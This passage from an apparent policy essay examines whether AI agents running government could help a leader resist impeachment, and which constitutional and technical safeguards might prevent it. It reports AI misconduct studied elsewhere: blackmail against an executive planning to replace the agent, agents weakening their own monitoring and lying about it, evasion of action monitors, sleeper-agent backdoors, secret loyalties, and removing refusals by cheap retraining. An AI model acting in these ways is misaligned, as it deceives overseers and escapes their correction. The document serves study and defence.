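| Building access | Cancel the successor's passes and lock ministry doors | Guards with keys, or a locksmith | Minutes to hours |
| Policing | List legislators as wanted criminals and misdirect patrols | Police chiefs, by going back to radio and paper | Hours |
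| Human soldiers | Issue orders that look genuine | Commanders, by refusing them | Minutes to hours |
| Armed machines | Surround the legislature and seize people | Whoever controls the machines' communications, or other armed forces | Hours to days, or not at all |

The quickest remedy would be for another administrator to cancel the president's accounts, which takes minutes. But removal votes are seldom a surprise, so a president could delete every other administrator's account beforehand. An American president would have longer to do this than a South Korean one, because an American president keeps full powers until the Senate convicts, while a South Korean president loses them at impeachment.

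If no other administrator remained, the successor would have to turn to the companies that run the systems. Contractors helped to develop 72 per cent of the deployed federal AI uses for which Brookings could find this information, although a company that built a system can't always switch it off. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon's AI portal offers products from several companies. If one company cut the president off, the agents might switch to another company's model. If the government ran a freely downloadable model on its own servers, no AI company could withdraw it, and somebody would have to go to the data centre and disconnect the machines.

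Companies might also hesitate while two people claimed to be president. After Juan Guaidó claimed Venezuela's presidency in 2019, the Bank of England withheld about 30 tonnes of the country's gold from Nicolás Maduro's government. British courts then spent years deciding who was entitled to it. Freezing the gold was much easier than settling who should control it. The successor in this example would need banks to block the old president's payments, which they could do within hours, and also to give the new government access to state money in time to pay its soldiers at the end of the month.

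Switching off all the agents would hurt the successor too. If they also paid pensions and scheduled hospital appointments, every hour without them would make the new government look incompetent. The old president could offer to keep services running in return for recognition, and the offer would be harder to refuse the more useful the agents were.

Communications would matter most in the first few hours. A message to every soldier claiming that the army stood by the president could sway officers who were waiting to see what others would do. Independent broadcasters would let the successor respond. A leader who had already taken control of the main channels, as Vladimiro Montesinos did in Peru, would have a much better chance of succeeding.

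In most of the cases in the table, someone on the spot can ignore the computer. A guard can open a door by hand, and a police officer can decline to arrest a legislator whom a database lists as a criminal. The old president could then use the accounts to cause disruption for a few hours or days, which could be dangerous but would probably not be enough to rule. Armed machines would change this, because the old president could use the accounts to order them to guard the data centre that held the accounts. The successor would then have to defeat the machines, wait for their batteries to run out or find a fault in their software.

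### Is obedience more democratic?

In *Executive Power in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Jack Goldsmith raises a respectable case for a more obedient bureaucracy in an interview with Rozenshtein. Voters elect the president but not the civil service, so officials who quietly obstruct a policy also obstruct the voters who chose it. Goldsmith asks why the result should be called a dictatorship if the AI obeyed the law as well as the president.

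Rozenshtein replies that nobody yet knows how to make AI reliably follow the law, and that a balance between the president, Congress and the civil service may reflect the public's wishes better than one person can. He also advises people to imagine the same power in the hands of a president they dislike.

Goldsmith's argument is stronger for everyday policy than for removal. An election gives a president a mandate to govern under a constitution, which also allows that mandate to end early. Once a legislature has lawfully removed a president, officials who keep obeying that person are no longer serving the voters. One can therefore consistently want a bureaucracy that promptly obeys the president and, after a removal, promptly obeys the successor. But AI agents that had learned one president's preferences might need retraining before they could serve another, and before the removal they would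 have just as promptly obeyed orders to hide the president's misconduct.

Goldsmith also doubts that the technology would work. In September 2025, US forces struck a boat that they said was carrying drugs, then struck it again. Trump later said he would not have wanted the second strike. A model trained on his earlier statements probably could not have reliably predicted this. Rozenshtein concedes that Trump's preferences are unstable, and that a model of them would add least in prominent cases, where advisers are already trying to guess what the president wants. But he argues that the model only has to represent the president better than the current chain of subordinates does.

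Rozenshtein also accepts that the government is unlikely to build a complete system of this kind in the next three to five years, though he thinks it could already use AI to score asylum applications. He adds that even a 10 per cent increase in a president's power would be serious. How much the extra power would help a president resist removal depends on where it lies. Automated asylum decisions would be of very little help to a president facing a Senate trial, but control of the machines guarding the presidential residence might help a lot.

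### Control and dependence

In *The Inevitable Presidential AI Model* (2026), Jason DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, replies to Rozenshtein that using AI to send information up to the president would give the president more power than using it to send the president's opinions down. He imagines a single model in the Oval Office that draws on specialised agents, perhaps one for each department. He finds few legal limits on it, because most rules on government AI are executive orders or agency directives, which a president does not have to follow.

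Such a model could make a president harder to surprise, for example by detecting that three senators had stopped returning calls or that a department was preserving documents for an investigation. But it would also keep a record of what the president had asked. DiNapoli thinks the law on presidential records would cover some of this material, and that Congress could refuse to pay for a model that didn't preserve it. Those records could become evidence in an impeachment, as Richard Nixon's tapes did, although DiNapoli expects disputes over executive privilege, the right a president claims to keep advice confidential.

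He also asks whether AI agents that took over the work of cabinet members would count as officers under the Constitution. The answer could affect use of the 25th Amendment, because software presumably couldn't sign the cabinet's declaration that a president was unable to serve. A president who left cabinet posts empty and used AI agents instead could make the procedure unworkable, at least until Congress named another body to replace the cabinet.

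A leader might also come to depend on the AI. Niu compares this to imperial China, where emperors kept the right to decide but lost much of the power to those who handled their paperwork. Under the Ming dynasty, secretaries attached a draft reply to each document, and the emperor approved it in red ink. He could reject the draft, but he had no time to write thousands of replies himself. Under the Tang, the palace eunuchs who carried urgent messages gradually gained the power to decide which ones the emperor saw first. Niu argues that AI that ranks documents and drafts decisions could put a modern leader in the same position.

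Niu gives good reason to doubt that a leader with obedient AI would be all-powerful, but people trying to remove such a leader can take only limited reassurance from the argument. In the Chinese examples, power passed to courtiers, not to the public. A dependent leader is easier to remove only if the people who maintain the AI system turn against the leader, as the head of the East German secret police turned against Erich Honecker. Dependence could also make a leader more reckless. DiNapoli and Niu both warn that AI models tend to tell users what they want to hear, and a president who believed that the army and the public were loyal might be more willing to defy a court.

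Niu also compares countries between 2016 and 2024, and finds that governments with more administrative capacity and more digital services have fewer publicly recorded AI failures. Niu attributes this to these governments handling failures internally, where voters never see them. If so, automation would make the public less likely to learn of failures even when nobody was trying to hide them. But capable governments may also make fewer mistakes, and a count of publicly recorded failures can't easily separate the two explanations.

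### What the next government could exploit

Even a government that automates carefully may create a future danger, because it can't choose who will inherit the system. Peterson (2026) models this problem mathematically in *AI Governance under Political Turnover*. To use AI lawfully, agencies have to turn vague legal principles into fixed tests that a proposed action passes or fails. These tests help auditors and courts spot abuses, but a later government can also study them and submit variations of a harmful action to learn which ones pass.

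Peterson gives the example of a president who wants to turn a regulatory agency against political opponents. With human staff, the president would have to persuade many officials to apply the rules selectively and give consistent justifications for doing so, and any of them might leak the plan. With an AI review process, a few loyal appointees could revise their case files until the software approved them.

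A simplified version of the model shows why the number of attempts matters. Let *p* be the chance that one attempt passes review, does real damage and stays in force long enough to matter. If a government makes *M* attempts at each of *N* approval points, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^(*MN*). The numbers below are invented for illustration.

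| Review process | *p* | Attempts at each point | Approval points | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Varied human reviewers | 0.1% | 20 | 10 | 18% |
| Standardised AI review | 1% | 20 | 10 | 87% |
| Standardised AI review, fewer attempts allowed | 1% | 5 | 10 | 39% |

The second row has a higher *p* because a standardised process gives consistent answers, so the government learns something from each rejection about how to word the next attempt. Human reviewers vary, so wording that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

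Peterson finds that the first rounds of standardisation can reduce the overall danger because they make blatant abuses easier to catch, so the model doesn't imply that agencies should avoid clear rules. Later rounds catch fewer additional abuses and make the tests easier to learn, so beyond some point more standardisation can do more harm than good. The paper has no data showing where that point lies or whether any government has reached it.

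A leader who worked this way would also be harder to impeach. Impeachment usually requires a specific act of wrongdoing, and each of the leader's actions would have a record showing it had passed review. Those seeking removal would have to argue that a long series of approved decisions added up to an abuse of power. That argument is easier to make in a confidence vote than before a constitutional court.

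## Whether AI systems would obey a leader who defies removal

The argument that AI could free a leader from removal assumes that the AI will obey the leader. Once a legislature or a court has acted against a president, an AI system may no longer be able to follow the president's orders while also serving the presidency, keeping to the supplier's terms and obeying the law. The assumption is easy to believe in ordinary times because following the president's orders usually means doing the other three as well.

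### Obeying a person, an office, a developer or the law

Developers could train an AI system to be loyal to one person, to obey whoever holds an office, to stay within limits the developer sets, or to refuse anything unlawful. The table shows whose orders each kind of system would follow.

| The AI obeys | While the president is suspended | After a lawful removal | When two people claim the office |
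|---|---|---|---|
| One person | The suspended president | The removed president | The person it was built to obey |
| The office | The acting president, if someone has updated the system | The successor, if someone has updated the system | Whoever controls the record of who is president |
| The developer | Whoever the company treats as its customer | Whoever the company treats as its customer | Whichever claimant the company chooses, or neither |
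| The law | The acting president, within legal limits | The successor, within legal limits | Whoever the system judges to be the lawful president |

Careless wording in an AI system's instructions would do the most harm while a leader is suspended but still in office. Yoon Suk Yeol remained South Korea's president for 111 days after the National Assembly suspended his powers. A system instructed to obey "the president" might have kept obeying him. A system instructed to obey whoever exercised the president's powers would have switched to Han Duck-soo on the evening of the suspension and to Choi Sang-mok 13 days later. The person who wrote the instruction would probably have done so long before, without thinking about impeachment.

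Real systems mix these kinds of obedience. A commercial model typically follows its developer's rules first and its customer's instructions second, and it refuses some requests that look illegal. It also cannot directly verify who is president. Its instructions come from an account, so a model meant to obey whoever holds an office can easily end up obeying whoever has the account's password.

### Two presidents in Lima

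On the night of 30 September 2019, two people claimed to be president of Peru. Martín Vizcarra had dissolved Congress that afternoon. The constitution let a president do this once Congress had denied confidence to two cabinets, but Congress had openly done so only once, in 2017. Vizcarra argued that Congress had in effect done so again by starting to choose judges for the Constitutional Tribunal even though his prime minister had asked for a confidence vote on how to choose them. The deputies who stayed in the chamber suspended Vizcarra for "temporary incapacity" and swore in the vice president, Mercedes Aráoz, as acting president.

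The commanders of the armed forces and the police backed Vizcarra that night, and Aráoz gave up her claim the next day. In January 2020 the Constitutional Tribunal ruled by four votes to three that the dissolution had been lawful.

Suppose AI agents had been running Peru's ministries. Agents with a singular loyalty to Vizcarra would have obeyed him, which was correct under the Tribunal's ruling, but only by luck. Agents that obeyed the office would have followed whoever could edit the government's list of office-holders, presumably Vizcarra's staff. Agents that obeyed the law would have had to decide for themselves whose orders were lawful, because the Tribunal didn't rule for another three and a half months, and even then three of its seven judges dissented.

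### What developers' rules say about seizing power

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave and ranks the instructions they receive. OpenAI's "root" rules come first, and no customer can override them. Its system-level rules come second, followed by instructions from the developer who builds a product on the model, and then those from the person using it. If a ministry built an assistant on an OpenAI model, it would count as the developer, and its instructions would outrank those of the officials using the assistant.

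AI systems rank instructions by where in the software they come from, not by who has the legal right to give them. When two instructions of the same rank conflict, the later one replaces the earlier one. A successor with access to a ministry's developer account could therefore quickly cancel the old president's instructions, but the old president could restore them just as quickly with the same access.

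The root rules could restrain both sides in a disputed succession, because they are mostly prohibitions, including bans on physically harming people and breaking the law. When two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing. That is a sensible default for a chatbot, but in a succession dispute, inaction helps whoever already holds power.

OpenAI also lists "red lines" that apply "across all deployments of our models", which on its face includes government and military ones. They rule out using the models for persecution, mass surveillance or "eroding participation in civic processes". They don't mention coups or leaders who defy removal, so a model would have to judge whether a particular order crossed one of these lines. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the document. The company updated it in August 2026, but the main changes announced in OpenAI's *Model Release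 Notes* (2026) concerned teenagers, false premises and how models describe their own abilities.

OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* says the company avoids broader moral rules because training models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's own view of what is good for society would mean "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The worry is reasonable, since few voters would want an AI company to decide which of their government's policies were good enough to carry out. But a ban on helping anyone take or keep power unlawfully would be much narrower. Forethought recommends that developers include such a ban in their models' published rules and in their contracts with governments.

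### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

In 2026 the US government and Anthropic fought in public over limits of this kind. The Defense Department has used Claude Gov, a version of Anthropic's model made for national security work, since March 2025. The terms allowed the department to analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic gave up most of its remaining restrictions but kept those two, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

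Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that AI allowed kinds of surveillance that existing law did not address. At a meeting on 24 February, defence secretary Pete Hegseth called these concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never hold a veto over the department. He gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, the department would either declare the company a supply chain risk, treating it as a danger to national security, or treat its services as essential to national security and use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide them without the restrictions.

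Amodei publicly replied that Anthropic accepted that the department, "not private companies, makes military decisions", but could not "in good conscience" agree. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth wrote that the department must have access to the models for "every LAWFUL purpose in defense of the Republic". Days later, he formally designated the company a supply-chain risk under two different laws.

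Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court, and the courts disagreed. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it, and struck down the designation under the first law. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during military operations. The majority held that weighing the risks of a new technology was part of the defence secretary's job, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

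Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

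Anthropic's restrictions on the Pentagon's use of Claude existed only in a contract, which the company had no technical means of enforcing. It could not see what the department asked Claude to do, and it could not change a model or shut it down once the department was using it. Claude Gov has a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but Anthropic can't read the scores and the monitor can't block anything. If a removed president kept using such a system, the company could object in public or sue, but it could not switch the system off.

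Whether an AI system refuses a government's requests also depends partly on which version the government buys. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used Anthropic's ordinary commercial model, which refused some of its requests. Anthropic then worked with the agency and other companies to make the model usable for the agency's work. A public health agency has good reason to want a model that will answer questions about diseases, but the episode shows that a supplier may treat a refusal to a government customer as a fault to fix.

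A government can also replace a supplier that refuses its demands. On the day of Trump's order, the federal personnel office blocked Claude and the government's purchasing agency moved to withdraw it from a shared AI service. The Treasury had removed it by the end of the following week. The Pentagon took longer, and by June had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, including OpenAI and Google, MeriTalk reports. The lawsuits may explain some of the delay. A president whose AI refused unlawful orders might therefore be able to replace an office chatbot within days, but still be replacing the AI in military systems when an impeachment trial ended.

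The Pentagon had a serious argument against letting suppliers set the limits. If a supplier could disable a country's military AI whenever it thought the president was acting unlawfully, an unelected company could decide a disputed removal. But an "all lawful uses" standard does not specify who decides what is lawful. Although it would forbid using AI to keep a removed president in power, government lawyers whom the president could dismiss would be the first to interpret it.

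### Do models refuse wrongful orders?

Researchers have mostly tested AI agents on smaller wrongs than keeping a removed president in power. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025), Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues had people instruct either a human or a language model to report die rolls for them, with higher reported numbers earning more money. When told to cheat as much as possible, the human agents complied about 25 to 40 per cent of the time, while the models complied more than half of the time. An explicit ban on cheating in this task reduced the models' compliance but usually did not end it.

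The models in that experiment date from 2024 or earlier, and lying about dice is much less serious than arresting a legislator. Models may refuse grave orders more often than trivial ones. Still, the result is evidence against assuming that an AI clerk would refuse wherever a human clerk would.

Whether an AI agent reports wrongdoing depends heavily on how its owner sets it up. *Why Do Language Model Agents Whistleblow?* (Agrawal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) gave agents tasks that exposed them to staged misconduct and measured how often they reported it to outsiders, such as regulators. The rate varied widely between model families. Prompting agents to act morally raised it substantially, while harder tasks, more tools and a detailed workflow lowered it. Agents in a government office would probably have all three, so a leader might keep them from reporting misconduct simply by giving them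 ordinary office work.

In other experiments, agents acted against the people they worked for. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic put models in charge of a fictional company's email. The agent learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 96 per cent of runs of the main test, and models from several other companies did so in most runs. Telling agents not to do such things made blackmail less common but did not stop it.

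The researchers designed the situation to leave the agent few other options, and they knew of no similar case in real use. Newer models may also behave differently. But if a successor announced plans to replace the old president's AI, the AI would be in a loosely similar position, and it might still have the old president's goals.

More recent evidence comes from outside such staged tests. In October 2026, OpenAI described two cases in which its agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's own safety monitoring, according to the ABC News article *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*. One agent then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the cause might be a "benign" excess of persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

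In December the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that the newest models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning, and are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows when asked to. When researchers told models to escape from weakly secured simulated enclosures, recent models got past a monitor that saw only their actions more often than earlier ones did.

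These findings weaken the premise that AI will obey the leader, but they don't make removal safer. An agent that misreads routine instructions might ruin a leader's plan, or it might go further than the leader asked. The people trying to remove the leader could not rely on it either. In the Institute's test, moreover, the models followed their instructions, and the overseers, who have the same job as a legislature or a court, had a harder task.

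Repeated attempts can also defeat a model that usually refuses, just as they can defeat an automated review. If the model refused 95 per cent of independent attempts, a leader who worded an unlawful order 14 different ways would have a slightly better than even chance of getting it to comply at least once. A new copy of a model has no memory of earlier requests unless somebody has arranged for it to keep one, whereas a colonel who has refused an order remembers it and may warn others.

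Copies of a model also tend to behave alike. On the night of martial law in Seoul, some officers obeyed, some stalled and a few refused. It took only a few to delay the helicopters. If one model had filled all their posts, most copies would probably have made the same choice. Depending on how the developer had trained the model, this uniformity could stop a self-coup or remove every obstacle to it.

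### Secret loyalties

A singular loyalty can be public, as when a government announces that its robots obey the president. A secret loyalty is harder to guard against, because the system appears to serve the law or the public while working for someone else. Forethought expects the heads of AI companies to pose the greatest danger, since they control how models are trained. A chief executive who had replaced most of the staff with obedient AI could order it to give the next model a secret loyalty. That model would help build later ones and could pass the loyalty on to them, until one of them controlled military robots. A president who wanted protection from removal might then need to make a deal only with that executive.

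Hubinger, Denison and colleagues showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) that a model can have hidden harmful behaviour. They trained models to behave well until the prompt indicated that the year had changed, and then to do damage. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour, and one form of training made the models better at hiding it.

A test can reveal an AI system's secret loyalty only if the test includes whatever triggers that loyalty. Removal is at least a foreseeable trigger, so auditors could simulate a vote to remove the president and see whose orders the system followed. This test would miss a system that also waited for a private signal, or one that detected the simulation and behaved well until it ended.

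Whether auditors find a model's hidden aim can also depend on their access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave a model a hidden aim and asked four teams to find it. Three teams could examine the model itself and its training data, and they succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, as an ordinary customer would, and failed. A legislature investigating a president's AI would at first have only the fourth team's level of access, unless a law or contract gave it more.

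The Pentagon feared that Anthropic's AI might secretly serve the company. An official's memo in the Anthropic case warned of a "black box controlled by a hostile party", with possible hidden biases or backdoors. Judge Lin found nothing in the record to support this, and noted that the department and its cloud suppliers test each new Claude model before using it. Neomi Rao, one of the appeal judges, still called the technology "a fundamental black box" at the hearing (Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*). If the Pentagon distrusted its own supplier's AI despite this testing, a legislature would have at least as much reason to distrust AI that the president had chosen.

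### Law-following AI

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues argue that developers should design AI agents used in high-stakes settings such as government to serve the people they work for only within the law, and to refuse illegal orders. They contrast such agents with "AI henchmen", which would break the law when that helped the people they served. Their proposal relies on the ability of current models to read and reason about ordinary legal texts, whereas older proposals required programmers to translate statutes into code. It gives priority to core parts of constitutional and criminal law.

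A law-following AI agent would often not need to know who was president to recognize an unlawful order. When Yoon ordered commanders to drag legislators out of the Assembly, nobody disputed that he held the office, but the order was still unlawful. Spying on judges or falsifying a vote count would normally be unlawful whoever gave the order. Even an agent that recognized only flagrantly unlawful orders could have refused the ones that mattered most in Seoul.

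The dispute in Lima would have been harder for a law-following agent. The table applies each side's view of the law to four orders the agent might have received that night.

| Order | If the dissolution was valid | If the dissolution was void | What the agent could safely do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay pensions as usual | Lawful | Lawful | Obey |
| Secretly read the Tribunal judges' messages | Unlawful | Unlawful | Refuse |
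| Keep the deputies out of the chamber | Probably lawful | Unlawful | Nothing, without taking a side |
| Carry out a decree signed by Aráoz | Unlawful | Lawful, if her appointment was valid | Nothing, without taking a side |

For the last two orders, the agent would have to interpret the constitution, wait for a court, or follow someone else's interpretation. Waiting would have favoured Vizcarra, who already had the support of the army and the police. If the agent decided for itself, the outcome of a dispute that divided Peru's highest constitutional judges four to three would depend on how a model happened to read a few clauses.

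Courts are the obvious bodies to settle disputes over removal, and O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether government AI could comply with court orders automatically. This would work well where judges are independent and quick, but badly in El Salvador, where judges chosen by Nayib Bukele's party ruled that he could run for immediate re-election. AI agents that followed the law as those judges interpreted it would have had no reason to refuse him. Tunisia had no Constitutional Court in 2021, so agents there would have had no ruling to follow.

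Until a court rules, a government usually follows its own lawyers. In the United States, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues legal interpretations that the executive branch treats as binding. In 2002 the office approved brutal interrogation methods in opinions that the government later withdrew. An AI agent told to accept the office's view of the law would have helped interrogators use them. O'Keefe and colleagues ask whether the office needs reform to stop biased opinions from approving harmful uses of AI. If agents could instead overrule the government's lawyers, their developers would gain considerable influence over what the law meant in practice.

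A leader can also exploit gaps in the law. Forethought imagines an AI company whose managers reject engineers' calls for further ethical limits and train a system to follow any legal instruction. The system then helps put secret loyalties into the next generation of AI, because no law forbids it. In another scenario, a popular president demands government AI with only minimal checks for legality, and the courts allow it. Both systems could pass as law-following yet lack much of the protection that law-following AI is meant to provide.

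Strict limits also carry a military risk. If soldiers can't override an agent's refusal, an enemy might learn to provoke refusals, for instance by making a lawful attack look like a war crime. O'Keefe and colleagues treat this as an open question. The risk resembles the appeal judges' fear of AI that shuts down during an operation. One answer would be to apply the strictest limits to AI used at home, where the targets of a self-coup are, and allow commanders more freedom abroad, though the same drone can often fly in both places.

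The hardest objection to relying on AI systems to refuse such a leader is that whoever holds a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can usually train it to stop refusing. In 2023 Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish removed most of the refusals from Meta's Llama 2, a freely downloadable model, for less than $200. Larger models cost more to retrain, and many governments use commercial models they are not free to modify. But a government that trained its own model, or ran a downloadable one, would not need a company's permission to retrain it.

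Retraining a law-following model would be difficult on the night of a self-coup, because engineers would have to do the work, test the new version and install it across the government, and any of them could refuse or reveal the plan. Such a model would therefore protect better against a president who acted suddenly, as Yoon did, than against one who prepared. A leader who planned ahead could order the retraining a year early and describe it as an upgrade.

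## Changes to removal rules and government AI that could preserve the check

Constitutions could give a leader who controls AI fewer chances to obstruct removal, and governments could buy and run AI in ways that make it harder to misuse. The usual objection to easier removal is that a partisan majority could also use it against a president who is merely unpopular, and Peru's experience shows how unstable a government can become when that happens.

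### Suspension and the length of removals

A leader can use government AI to resist removal only while still in control of that AI. The table shows how long leaders kept control in four removals, counting from the first vote that passed.

| Leader | First vote | Final decision | Days between | Days with full powers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fernando Lugo | 21 June 2012 | 22 June 2012 | 1 | 1 |
| Dilma Rousseff | 17 April 2016 | 31 August 2016 | 136 | 25 |
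| Park Geun-hye | 9 December 2016 | 10 March 2017 | 91 | 0 |
| Yoon Suk Yeol | 14 December 2024 | 4 April 2025 | 111 | 0 |

Rousseff kept her powers until the Senate voted on 12 May to try her. The United States does not suspend impeached presidents, so Donald Trump kept his powers for the 49 days between his first impeachment and his acquittal.

The 25 days before Rousseff's suspension would be a long time for AI agents. Forethought expects AI more advanced than today's to do a month's or even a year's thinking in a day. At that rate, one system could do between two and 25 years of work to save a president before a suspension began. It could search government records for something to use against each wavering senator, move administrator accounts to loyal staff and delete evidence. But extra thinking wouldn't speed up everything, since intimidating or bribing a senator would still take time.

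Suspension takes effect only after the first vote, and leaders usually see that vote coming. Park had 46 days between the broadcast about Choi Soon-sil's tablet and the vote to impeach her. Rousseff had 137 days after the speaker of the Chamber accepted the request to impeach her. Yoon had 11 days after declaring martial law. Automatic suspension also gives a leader more reason to stop the first vote by any available means.

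A constitution could instead freeze particular powers earlier. Abebe notes that Zambia's president may not dissolve the National Assembly while facing impeachment, and that Turkey's president may not call elections while under investigation. Abebe suggests similar limits on appointments, pardons and emergency powers. A country with an automated bureaucracy could also freeze the president's power to change the AI agents' instructions or dismiss their administrators. The president could otherwise keep governing, so a mistaken accusation would do less damage.

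Suspension can take powers from a leader who is later reinstated. When South Korea's National Assembly impeached Han Duck-soo, the acting president, in December 2024, it treated a simple majority as enough because his actual office was prime minister. He was suspended for 87 days before the Constitutional Court reinstated him. Abebe recommends suspending a president only at an advanced stage and with protections such as a supermajority vote. These conditions would have prevented Han's suspension, but they would also give a legislative shield more chances to protect a leader.

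### Lower thresholds and secret ballots

Lowering the number of votes needed for removal would make it harder for a leader's allies in the legislature to block it, but perhaps by less than one might expect. If the US Senate had needed three-fifths instead of two-thirds, it would have convicted Andrew Johnson in 1868 and still acquitted Trump in 2021, when 57 senators voted to convict. A simple-majority rule would have led to both being convicted, but it would also have exposed every president facing a hostile Congress to removal.

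A lower threshold would also do little about surveillance if members still had to defect in public. In the earlier hypothetical revolt, 55 of 100 legislators oppose the leader and twelve members of the leader's own party want to join them, but most of the twelve wait for colleagues to go first. The next table shows the fewest people the leader would have to deter.

| Votes needed for removal | Members defect openly, one after another | Members vote secretly |
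|---|---|---|
| 67 | 1 | 1 |
| 60 | 1 | 8 |

In the open process, deterring one of the three boldest members stops the revolt at 57 votes, which is too few under either threshold. In a secret ballot, members don't have to wait for one another, so all twelve can vote for removal. The leader would then have to change eight votes to bring the total below 60. Combining a secret ballot with a 60-vote threshold therefore helps far more than lowering the threshold alone. Secrecy also helps more at 67 votes than the table shows, because a threat is less frightening when the leader can't check how members voted.

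Secrecy also makes bribery harder. Abebe points out that open ballots let presidents or their opponents pay for votes they can verify. A secret vote would have made it harder for Vladimiro Montesinos, who made Peruvian legislators sign receipts for their bribes, to check that they voted as agreed.

AI surveillance could break that secrecy, for example by analysing camera footage or a member's private messages. Paper ballots and a ban on phones in the chamber would help. A party can also defeat a secret ballot by ordering its members to leave. South Korea's Assembly votes on impeachment in secret, but on 7 December 2024 most of Yoon's party walked out, and colleagues could see who stayed. The walkout delayed his impeachment by a week.

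Secret voting is less democratic because voters can't find out how their own representatives voted. The U.S. Constitution lets a fifth of the members present demand a recorded vote, so 20 senators could force one even if the other 80 wanted secrecy.

Countries that make removal easier can limit how often legislators may try. Tanzania requires a wait of 20 months before a second motion on some grounds, and the Philippines allows one impeachment proceeding a year against the same official. These limits discourage harassment, but a leader's allies can use up the year's attempt on a weak complaint. In July 2025, the Philippine Supreme Court threw out the impeachment of Vice President Sara Duterte partly because earlier complaints had triggered the one-year limit.

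### Courts, new elections and a place to meet

Requiring a court to confirm a removal is the best answer to AI-made evidence and to doubts about real evidence, because judges can test the evidence. They can also stop a purely partisan removal. But a court has few members, which makes them easy to watch and threaten. In South Korea, when all nine seats on the court are filled, a president needs the votes of only four justices to stay in office.

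Removal can also depend on what happens when judges do nothing. Azerbaijan's Constitutional Court has a week to sign the legislature's decision to remove a president, and if it doesn't, the decision lapses, so judges there could save a president by waiting. A constitution could instead let the decision take effect if the court doesn't act, but a legislature could then benefit from preventing the court from sitting.

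Deadlines limit how long a leader can use AI to influence the judges, but they also leave less time to establish the facts. Bulgaria's court must decide within a month, and Angola's whole process must end within 120 days. Giving judges sole power to remove a leader carries a different risk. Until 2013, only the Supreme Court could remove Honduras's president. Congress had no lawful way to act against Manuel Zelaya after he lost its support, and in 2009 soldiers flew him to Costa Rica.

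Holding a new election after a removal would help counter an AI campaign to persuade people that the successor stole the presidency, because a successor who had just won an election could rebut that claim much more easily. Abebe cites research suggesting that removal is more likely to end political paralysis when an election follows. Requiring an election also gives a vice president less reason to plot against the president.

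If a removal leads to an election, AI could be used to persuade voters, and an acting president might use the government's AI to win. The Central African Republic bars its interim president from running in the election, changing the constitution or reconstituting the government. A similar rule could stop an interim leader from retraining or replacing the government's AI. Legislators may be less willing to remove a leader if they must then stand for election too, as they must after some removals in Ecuador.

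None of these reforms helps if legislators can't meet. South Korea amended its martial law act in July 2025 to bar soldiers and police from entering the Assembly without the speaker's permission, and to make obstructing its members a crime. A human guard may hesitate before committing a crime, but a machine will stay out only if someone has built the rule into its software. Whoever controls the software can also remove the rule. The consumer drone maker DJI for years used such software to keep its drones away from American airports, then replaced the blocks with warnings in January 2025.

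Legislatures can also prepare to meet elsewhere, including online. Brazil's Congress began voting remotely in 2020 because of the pandemic. But remote sittings depend on networks that the leader may be able to cut, and on reliably verifying that the person on screen is the member. Protecting the legislature's ability to meet and vote also doesn't ensure that the leader will comply with the result. Tunisia's deputies met online in 2022, and President Kais Saied responded by dissolving their parliament.

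### Control of the government's AI

After a removal, access to government AI should pass to the lawful successor without the old leader's help. There is a precedent in nuclear command. The codes identifying Trump as the person entitled to order a nuclear strike stopped working at noon on 20 January 2021, although he was in Florida. That handover was easy because everyone knew the time in advance. After a removal, somebody has to tell the AI system that the presidency has changed hands, and the old leader may tell it that no change has taken place.

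Splitting control of government AI among branches could prevent one person from deciding how it is used. Forethought proposes that no individual should command enough military AI to stage a coup. Orders would pass through several officials or need their joint approval, possibly with a judicial veto. A similar rule could govern administrator accounts. Cryptography already allows a system to require any *k* of *n* keys, so no keyholder can act alone.

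Suppose officials from different branches hold five keys, and the system changes hands when enough of them agree.

| Keys needed | Keyholders a removed leader needs to block the handover | Keyholders plotters need to lock out a lawful leader |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 2 | 4 |

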